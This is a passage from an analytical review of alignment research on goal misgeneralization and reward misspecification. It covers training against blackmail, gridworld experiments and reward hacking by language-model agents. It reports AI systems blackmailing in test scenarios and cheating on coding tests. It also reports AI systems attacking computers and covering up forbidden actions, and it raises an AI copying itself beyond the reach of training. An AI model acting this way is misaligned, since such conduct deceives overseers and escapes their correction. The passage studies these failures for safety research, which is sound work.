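| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice therefore worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases.

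Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on the artificial dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

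This is good evidence for part of Millidge's view. The advice trained the model to judge other people's choices, and the tests measured what it did itself, so better judgement led to better action. But the tests were new only to the model's safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 could already write a blackmail letter, and before the extra training it sometimes did. The researchers also built the situations themselves, just as CoinRun's designers could move the coin. The model was already capable of reaching all of these states, so the experiment can't show whether values learned at one level of ability would guide a model at a much higher one. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

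### Documents about good character

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what a model expected of AIs before it learned to hold conversations. They trained it on invented articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. With a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation.

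The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers took four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the documents, and trained all four in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned remained so. This is encouraging, but the later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

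They also found that, after reading the documents, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This gap, which persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, is a small sign of the difference between knowing a value and holding it. Still, models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorize it.

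The documents a model reads before alignment training can even determine which values it learns from that training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave models documents about a specification of their intended behaviour, then ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had read about different specifications. As with the yellow line in the maze, the training examples alone were consistent with several ways of generalizing, but here the researchers could influence which one the model adopted.

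OpenAI had less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model whose behaviour changed on tests close to the documents it had read. The effect disappeared on more realistic tests of conversation and tool use, even though the model could already handle those situations. On those tests, it made no substantial difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models and materials, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but documents about good character evidently don't always work.

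A training method may carry over better than any one model's values. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each agent proposed a method and tested it in training runs of about half an hour. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing.

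This supports the hope that developers can keep training in step with ability, since a fix they find on one model may work on a bigger one. But it doesn't show that a small model's values would survive if that model became more capable. The agents also worked only on problems that public benchmarks can already measure, which would not include a rival goal that no current model has had the chance to reveal.

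### A less favourable view from inside Anthropic

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, is more pessimistic about progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than a measured experimental result, but it comes from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later.

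The two can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that carried over well and another that did not, and they reached the better kind only after trying many variations. Developers working on a different problem may not know which kind they have until they test the model in new situations.

Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A model can't break into a computer until it has the skill to find a weakness, so these cases are closer than a fictional dilemma to the situations that concern Soares. The incidents alone don't show whether the model had a bad goal, misunderstood its instructions, or mistook a real system for part of an exercise, and the team now spends much of its time investigating such cases.

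It is becoming harder to tell whether a model really holds a value by reading what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers may increasingly have to examine a model's internal activity, because its written reasons will show less of how it reached a decision.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

An AI can also fail without pursuing any particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a part that is the same on every attempt and a part that varies between attempts:

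Error = Bias² + Variance

They define incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average but has a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 1. A third model, which alternates between 11 and 15, has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

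The distinction matters because a model pursuing a rival goal should err in a consistent direction, while chance errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. Averaging four independent answers from the third model would cut the variance from 4 to 1 but leave the bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues measured this in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, using programming tasks, safety tests, and questions about science and general knowledge. Errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were no more coherent, and sometimes less so.

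The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This parallels Millidge's claim about as directly as an experiment of this size could. But every training example led to the correct target, so the experiment didn't test which goal the networks would learn if two goals fitted the same examples.

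Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They think this makes it relatively more important to avoid rewarding the wrong thing during training, since that mistake produces bias.

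Their measurements give some reason to doubt that ability automatically makes an AI pursue one goal consistently, but they are less relevant to goals that earlier training left untested. To calculate bias, a researcher needs to know the right answer, and the tests cover only situations that a model can enter now. A rival goal that affects behaviour only in some later state adds nothing to either part of the error, just as it doesn't reduce an agent's reward while the agent has yet to reach that state. A model could make almost entirely random errors on hard tasks and still have a consistent preference about, say, accepting a shutdown. The tasks were hard for these models, but they were harder versions of familiar problems, and models have improved a great deal since the researchers chose them in the summer of 2025.

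### Good behaviour with limited options

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), called most language models of the time pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future systems. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want, he thought he would probably pick Claude, though it would be close.

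Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models. The report lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

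METR, an organization that evaluates the dangers of AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the models' alignment training or the company's safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

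A short calculation shows why the reason for a model's good behavior matters. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having learned a harmful rival goal, and would always behave well if it had learned the intended goal instead. If the harmful options are still beyond its reach, so that a model with the rival goal would have a 90% chance of behaving well so far, a clean record lowers the 20% only to about 18%. If those options were already within reach and a model with the rival goal had only a 10% chance of passing them up, the same record would lower the 20% to about 2%.

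Most of the available record is less informative because it comes from situations in which the AI could not have succeeded in going rogue. Carlsmith calls the situations in which it could succeed "dangerous inputs". A model that isn't capable enough to succeed anywhere has never encountered one, however many conversations it has handled well. Its good behaviour is evidence about the situations it has been in, and Millidge's argument gives some reason to expect the same behaviour in new ones, but the record alone can't confirm this.

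The limits on capability are also changing. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it much more access to unpublished information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

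## Whether an agent's own progress brings out a wrong goal

An agent's good behavior in familiar situations doesn't establish what it will do once its own progress puts it in an unfamiliar one. In Tree Gridworld, which Shah and colleagues described in October 2022, researchers could watch that transition from start to finish. The agent creates the unfamiliar situation by getting better at its task.

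### A forest that disappears

The world is a 10-by-10 grid that starts with 10 trees. The agent sees the whole grid, walks around it and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. It learns as it goes, and nobody resets the grid. There is no separate test, so the agent's training data are everything that has happened to it so far. Shah and colleagues used 256 copies of the grid.

Whenever there are fewer than 10 trees, a new one may grow in a random empty square. The chance of this at each step is

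r = max(r<sub>min</sub>, r<sub>max</sub> × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n<sub>max</sub>))

where *n* is the number of trees standing and n<sub>max</sub> is 10. The maximum rate, r<sub>max</sub>, is 0.3, and the minimum, r<sub>min</sub>, is one in a million. The formula gives these values:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
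| 1 | 0.09 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Shah and colleagues mark four points in the agent's history. At point A, the agent is bad at chopping and trees are plentiful. If it takes 20 steps to chop each tree, for example, a replacement will usually grow long before it fells the next one. The grid stays nearly full, so an agent that wants to chop as many trees as possible over the long run has no reason to act differently from one that wants to chop as fast as possible.

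By point B the agent has become skilled. If it now needs only three steps per tree, it removes 0.33 trees per step, which is more than the forest can replace at any density. The agent keeps chopping as the number of trees falls. At point C the forest is gone, and the agent gets almost no reward for a long time. By point D it has learned to chop sustainably by cutting less when trees are scarce.

This is a very simple case of agent-induced distribution shift. Nobody changed the world or the reward here, whereas in CoinRun the researchers moved the coin.

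The agent passed through sparser forests on its way to a bare one, so it might have learned sooner to leave some trees standing. It probably didn't because the early drops in regrowth were small and came some time after the chopping that caused them. Under the formula, going from nine trees to five lowers the rate of regrowth by only 22%, while felling the last tree divides it by about 87,000. Christiano hopes that gradual progress will produce small failures before large ones, but this forest collapsed suddenly even though the agent's skill grew gradually.

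An agent can also easily cut down the last tree by accident. Two random squares on the grid are between six and seven steps apart on average, and an agent seven steps from the only remaining tree has a slightly better than even chance of reaching it before another grows.

### Damage that training can and cannot repair

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The agent behaved well while it was weak and ruined the forest when it became strong, as the pessimists would expect. But the same training that produced the ruinous policy later corrected it, without anybody redesigning the reward or noticing the problem, as Christiano's view predicts.

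The correction depended on r<sub>min</sub>. With a minimum rate of zero, a bare grid stays bare, and the agent never recovers. The next table varies the minimum rate and compares the wait on a bare grid with the best sustainable harvest, about 0.29 trees per step:

| Minimum rate | Average wait for a tree | Harvest lost in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 29 trees |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 steps | 2,900 trees |
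| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps | 288,000 trees |
| 0 | forever | everything |

The agent makes the same mistake in every row. Of the five conditions for continual training to work, the grid easily satisfies those on continued training and accurate feedback, so the agent recovers if its first error is survivable and otherwise fails permanently.

Having 256 copies helps the agent recover. If all of them are bare, a tree will appear in one about every 3,900 steps, giving the agent another chance to learn. For example, it might leave that tree standing long enough for a second to grow beside it, and learn that waiting leads to more trees. The copies do less to prevent the original mistake, because they all follow the same policy and tend to overcut at around the same time. A few copies that ran well ahead of the rest could have revealed the danger while most of the forests were still standing.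 The same would be true of an AI system that a company runs in many places at once.

Shah and some of his colleagues are gloomier in a forum post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*. They argue that continual learning makes little difference, because an AI that is acting is always in a "test" situation, with its past experience as the training. They add that an AI with a wrong goal could take an action that ends its training, such as starting a copy of itself on a server where the training doesn't reach it. This is a good reason not to rely on continual learning alone. But the claim that continual learning makes little difference seems too strong for Tree Gridworld, where it made the disaster temporary rather than permanent.

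The evidence is also thin for the tree gridworld experiment, which comes up often in this debate. Shah and colleagues did not release their code. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a course project, rebuilt the environment from the published description and trained an agent in it for about an hour, but did not test the main result.

### Did the agent have the wrong goal?

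Shah and colleagues interpret the deforestation as goal misgeneralization. In their view, the agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible when it should have learned to chop them sustainably. But perhaps it had a good goal and just didn't know how trees regrow.

Langosco and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goals to the reward function. The reward for a tree was always 1 point, and regrowth is a fact about the environment, so by this standard the agent made a capability error rather than pursuing a wrong goal. A newcomer to a forest who wanted a lifetime's supply of wood could make the same error.

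The other interpretation also has some support. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent could have carried out the intended task, and to spare a tree it only had to stand still or walk elsewhere. The agent could also see how many trees were left. Friedl and colleagues include a similar requirement in their formal definition, which counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent remains robustly capable in the new situation. They prove that training in an environment that fits two substantially different goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere, but this doesn't establish which kind of failure occurred in the forest.

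Ngo and colleagues point out that better predictions cure incompetence but not a wrong goal, which suggests a sharper test. One could give the agent an accurate forecast of regrowth and see whether it still cuts down the last tree. Sparing the tree would show that it had been ignorant, while cutting it down would show that its goal was wrong, at least from the designers' point of view. But Shah and colleagues' agent learned how to act and how much reward to expect, without a separate model of the forest that anyone could correct. It may not have had a belief that "trees come back" separate from a goal to "chop the nearest tree".

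Even an agent with accurate forecasts might cut down the last tree if it were impatient enough. Suppose it leaves one tree standing and fells only the ones that grow beside it. Ignoring the time it spends walking, its future harvest is worth

0.087 × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, this comes to 8.6 trees, far more than the single tree it could have now. If γ is 0.9, it comes to only 0.8, so cutting down the last tree pays better. Impatience is probably not the explanation here, because the agent eventually chopped sustainably under the same training.

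Ignorance seems the simpler explanation, though the experiment can't settle the question. The mechanism is similar either way, because the agent was too weak to reach the situation that would have taught it better. The answer matters more for predictions about other systems. If agents ruin forests because they don't know how forests work, an agent that has read about forestry should do better.

A fishing simulation for language models gives some support to this. Several copies of a model share a fish stock for 12 simulated months and decide how much to catch. The simulation ends if they exhaust the stock. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that most of the weaker models failed, including GPT-3.5 and all the Llama and Qwen models in the comparison. They typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first month and ran out within a month or two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3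 took less than half at first and kept the fishery going for the whole year.

The researchers then told the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took the same amount. Several weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, lasted longer, while the Llama-2 models did not improve. A short reminder probably would not help a model whose only aim was to catch fish as fast as possible, so some of these failures look like poor foresight. However, sharing a fishery also requires cooperation, which a lone woodcutter doesn't need. The models also had not learned to fish by trial and error, and they differed in many ways besides ability.

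### When the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues' other gridworld, Monster Gridworld, provides a comparison that the forest lacks. In this game of apples, shields and monsters, when a monster attacks an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shields are therefore worth collecting only while monsters remain.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and then tested them all for 200 steps. Agents rarely had time to get rid of the monsters in 25 steps. In the longer test, an agent that was good at collecting shields would use them up on monsters until no monsters were left. Its own success therefore led an agent trained on 25-step episodes into a state it had rarely seen in training, where it still favoured shields more than agents trained on longer episodes did.

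All these agents had the same world and the same correct reward, so the difference came from the length of their training episodes, and therefore from which states they visited. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent can carry a habit into a state it has rarely seen, and that visiting that state during training can prevent this. But a time limit, rather than a lack of skill, kept the state out of training. If the short-episode agent had become fast enough to clear the grid in ten steps, it would have had 15 steps left to learn about apples.

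Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. In both experiments, the agent kept pursuing something that had helped it earn reward during training, even after it no longer helped.

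In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares distinguishes two ways a more capable AI can go wrong. The AI might have had one mistaken goal all along, like the AI in Arbital's smiles story. Or its kind behaviour might have come from a balance of other desires, such as for energy and memory, that happened to make people happy while it was weak. The monster agent is closer to the second case. It collected both apples and shields, and the mixture looked like good judgement as long as there were monsters. An engineer who searched such an agent for one mistaken version of the intended goal might not find one.

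Neither gridworld gives much idea of how often this happens. In a comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah recalled that the monster agent at first learned to run away and ignore the shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. Tree Gridworld was originally going to be a never-ending version of the same game, but the team could not find a learning algorithm that worked on it, so they removed the shields and monsters to make the task learnable. They also tried ideas that never worked well enough to publish. In one, they wondered if a language model that summarized news articles would learn to value stating facts, and then invent some when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes invented facts, but it seemed to Shah to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a goal.

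### Sudden failures under a faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied more systematically what happens as agents become more capable. They built nine faulty reward functions for four simulations: road traffic, COVID response, blood sugar control, and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty reward, which they call the proxy, and scored them on a separate "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted.

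In one traffic simulation, the AI controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which can earn a higher reward. Suppose, for example, that the car merges and all 21 cars then drive at 80 km/h. The average speed is 80 km/h. If the car stays on the ramp and the other 20 drive at 100 km/h, the average is about 95 km/h, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

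Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With larger networks, the true reward fell under five of the nine faulty rewards, abruptly in four of them. They call these abrupt changes phase transitions, because the larger networks followed a different kind of strategy that was hard to predict from the trend among smaller ones. They also varied how long agents trained, how precisely they could act and how well they could observe their surroundings. In the examples they report, increasing any of these tended to lower the true reward, though sometimes only slightly.

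Greater ability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and judged it by the ordinary game score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored higher on both measures. The proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated in most of the cases where agents exploited the proxy, so a designer who checked that correlation could have been reassured just before the true reward collapsed.

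The experiment resembles Arbital's story about smiles, in which a fixed objective becomes harmful when new options appear, but it is much weaker evidence about goal distinctions that training never tested. The agents in the traffic simulation did what their training rewarded, and more of the same training would not have taught them to merge. In another Riverraid test, where the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first improved the true reward and then reduced it. In Tree Gridworld, the reward was correct throughout and eventually corrected the agent's behavior. Pan and colleagues also compared separately trained networks of different sizes, so the abrupt changes they found are differences between agents, not changes in one agent over time.

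A formula from Hägele and colleagues makes the contrast more exact. They divide an AI's consistent error into two parts:

Bias = Bias<sub>mesa</sub> + Bias<sub>spec</sub>

Bias<sub>mesa</sub> is the average gap between the AI's behaviour and the objective it trained on. Bias<sub>spec</sub> is the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. The stopped car is an example of Bias<sub>spec</sub>, and the felled forest is an example of Bias<sub>mesa</sub>. Hägele and colleagues expect Bias<sub>mesa</sub> to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, so they worry that Bias<sub>spec</sub> would dominate under poorly chosen objectives. In Tree Gridworld, the agent's behaviour fitted its objective worse at point C than at point A, even though it had become far better at chopping, which suggests that Bias<sub>mesa</sub> need not shrink steadily.

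In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of error has occurred. InstructGPT would give detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful, but they had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, the model had generalized wrongly from a sound reward. If they would have marked a refusal down, the reward itself was at fault. Shah and his colleagues asked the developers, who guessed that different raters would have disagreed.

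Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could spot the failures without access to the true reward. The program measured how differently each agent acted from a trusted agent of moderate ability. A perfect detector would always score a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, and guessing would do so half the time. Every detector they tried did so less than 60% of the time on at least one task. A more capable agent may act differently because it has found a loophole or because it is better at the task, and the distance between two policies doesn't distinguish the two cases.

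### Evidence from language-model agents

Recent experiments use language models, which are closer to the systems people are worried about. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a well-known set of safety tests, also set on small grids, into text. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on four of the tests.

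The most relevant environment is Island Navigation, because its reward is correct. The model has to reach a goal square without walking into the water. It loses a point for each step, and an episode ends when it enters either the goal or the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, which, from their written reasoning, they appeared to mistake for the goal. The reward did little to correct them, because a model that drowns after five steps loses 5 points, while one that wanders for 50 steps loses 50. In one training run, the 14-billion-parameter model reached the real goal and scored close to the maximum, but it did not do so reliably in other runs.

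Greater ability seems to have helped here, if it had any effect. The smaller models were also confused about what they were looking at, so it would be an overstatement to say that they competently pursued the wrong goal.

In two of the other tests, the reward was faulty in the same way as in Pan and colleagues' simulations. One was a race in which the model was supposed to complete laps but earned points for entering certain squares in the right direction. Before training, the models scored poorly by every measure. Afterwards, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth over a single square. They earned about 22 points of visible reward but scored close to 0 on the designers' hidden measure, where a model that completed laps could have scored about 50.

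Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' early competence. The models understood the grid well enough to find a nearby source of points at once, and then had little reason to try anything else. In another test, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed settling on one source but didn't prevent it. So skill can narrow what a language model experiences, as it did for the agent that kept to two short paths in a T-shaped maze.

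One of their observations suggests how progress could expose bad behaviour. They tested a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without further training, on whether it avoids being shut down, and it did very well by the hidden measure. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that triggers a shutdown for an object to collect, and had walked straight into it. A model that understood the square might have gone around it. Good behaviour that rests on a misunderstanding could therefore disappear when the model improves, and the score alone would not show this.

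Other recent studies of cheating on programming and reasoning tasks reach different conclusions about whether more capable models cheat more or less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests, then used hidden tests to check whether the software really worked. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, but even the best still had one.

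A weak model may cheat because it can't get the reward honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that models in training went back to cheating after a period of solving problems honestly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct stayed honest, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, relapsed. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models relapsed. This result is well controlled because the researchers changed how much honest work was rewarded while keeping the model the same. It suggests that a model can become more honest as it becomes more able, as long as its tasks don't get harder at the same rate.

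But cheating also takes skill. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models began to cheat at about the time their real performance levelled off or fell, which fits the idea that they cheat when honest progress runs out. The same models cheated less on difficult programming problems than on simpler ones, probably because it was harder to get away with. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) planted a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner than models that didn't, but both eventually did so almost all the time.

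None of these experiments isolates the effect of an agent's own progress on an untested goal. In most of them, the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. Others compared different models, or could not separate the model's goal from its grasp of the task. In a better experiment, researchers would follow one language model as it improves under a correct reward, in a world where only the improved model can reach a state that distinguishes the two goals. They would score the model on both goals, as researchers did for the mouse and the cheese, and teach some copies in advance how that state works, to rule out ignorance as the cause of any wrong behaviour.

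*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the existing examples. It argues that none comes close to the degree of misgeneralization a catastrophe would need, and that many depend on very simple systems. Any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. The paper reports that one model, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, recognized that it should not do so at all costs.

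This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a ruined forest on a 10-by-10 grid as a forecast. The reply that appeals to language models' understanding is less convincing, because an agent can have the relevant knowledge and fail to act on it, as GPT-3.5 did when it emptied the lake even though it could have explained overfishing.

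## Whether later training replaces an early goal

Suppose an agent with the wrong goal reaches a state where pursuing that goal reduces its reward, and it is still being trained, as Christiano expects. By then it may have pursued the goal for a long time, and new training does not necessarily remove what the agent learned earlier. The woodcutting agent in Tree Gridworld changed its behavior after it had destroyed the forest, but its task stayed the same throughout. Brown and Young studied the question more directly by training agents to seek one kind of object and then another.

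### Two goals in a row

Each agent moved around a maze of 8 by 8 squares, which it saw as a picture. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ended after 200 steps if it hadn't got there. Every episode had a new maze, but the goal always had the same colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals.

Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each goal, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal, which gave them 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. They skipped blue second goals because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways. For a later part of the work, they added 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of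 298.

In the tests, each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects, one pair to a maze. Some pairs included a colour or shape that had never been a goal. An agent trained without distractors to reach red crosses would have earned the same reward in training by seeking anything red or anything cross-shaped, so the test mazes were distinguishing states.

To summarize an agent's choices, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If objects A and B have scores V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub>, the chance that the agent picks A over B is

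1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

If A scores 400 points higher than B, the agent should pick A about ten times out of eleven. Such scores can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent, so that if it favours A over B and B over C, it also favours A over C. The choices were mostly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties.

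The first goal usually had a clear effect on these preferences. One agent learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses. It came to value crosses, but it still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, a colour or shape that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in similar agents that had never trained on it. The agents had learned their second goals too, as their reward often fell when the goal changed but recovered quickly.

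The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained only on red crosses had a stronger preference for crosses than for red. Another agent was trained on red diamonds first and red crosses second. Its preference for red became stronger, and its preference for crosses was much weaker than the first agent's. This makes sense because an agent that already goes to red things will find the red crosses and has little reward left to gain by learning their shape.

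The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature. The cross shape often had much less influence when it was part of the second goal than when it was part of the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden ("latent") numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

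Let φ be a list of ten ones and zeros that records which of four colours and six shapes an object has, and let *w* be the ten hidden numbers. A ten-by-ten table, S, describes how easily the network learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. The value of an object to the simulated agent is

v = φ · Sw

In a maze with only the goal in it, the chance that the simulated agent goes there is

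Π = e<sup>v</sup> / (1 + e<sup>v</sup>)

Training changes *w* in small steps so as to increase

J = Π + τ h(Π)

where h(Π) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of uncertainty that is greatest when Π is one half. The number τ stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The direction of fastest increase is

∇J = (1 − τv) Π(1 − Π) S<sup>T</sup>φ

where S<sup>T</sup> is S with its rows and columns swapped. This is zero when v = 1/τ. A stage of training that runs to completion therefore brings the goal's value to 1/τ, making the smallest change to *w* that will do so, and then stops. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first one left.

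A simplified example reproduces the main findings. Suppose τ is 0.5, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 2. Suppose also that every feature starts at zero, all are equally easy to learn, and learning about one doesn't affect the others.

| Feature | After red diamonds | After red diamonds, then red crosses | After red crosses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
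| Cross | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds one more point, split equally between colour and shape, so red rises to 1.5 and cross to 0.5, while diamond stays at 1. A red diamond is then worth 2.5 and a red cross 2, so this simulated agent would still prefer its old goal after a stage of training on the new one. If the old goal had been a blue diamond, all four features would have ended at 1, regardless of which goal was trained first.

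To apply the method to real agents, Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a starting value, 57 numbers altogether, and used the same 57 for every agent. They measured the error of the predictions by KL divergence, so lower figures are better:

| Prediction method | All agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
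| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Elo scores fitted directly to each agent's choices would have an error of 0.092, so the method could still improve. But the middle column is impressive, because the method predicted how agents would behave after training on two goals using only agents trained on one. The predictions became much worse when the method left out the first stage and only slightly worse when it left out the order of the stages, so in these mazes, which goals an agent had learned to seek mattered far more than when it had learned them.

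The exact figures are tentative. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change which goal an agent learns. All the agents also had the same network design and learning algorithm, and none had more than two stages of training.

### When the old goal costs reward

In the second stage of the main experiment, an agent that had learned to seek blue diamonds encountered only red crosses, so training never penalized its first goal. The experiment shows that a goal can survive a long period of training on something else, but not that it would survive training against that goal, which is the kind Christiano has in mind.

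The agents with distractors come closer to that case. If the maze contains both a goal and a distractor, the simulated training changes *w* in the direction

(1 − Π<sub>g</sub>) S<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>g</sub> − Π<sub>d</sub> S<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>d</sub>

where *g* stands for the goal and *d* for the distractor. The second term lowers the value of the distractor, and it is largest when the agent often goes to the distractor by mistake.

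In the simplified example, suppose the agent has learned to seek blue diamonds and now trains on red crosses. If the new mazes contain no blue diamonds, both objects end up with a value of 2, so the agent chooses them equally often. If every new maze has a blue diamond as a distractor, the value of blue diamonds falls from 2 to about 0.07, while that of red crosses rises to 2.7. The agent then chooses the cross about 93% of the time when offered both. These figures are calculated from the equations rather than measured in an experiment. However, the equations predicted the behavior of real agents with distractors well, even when Brown and Young fitted them to agents without distractors.

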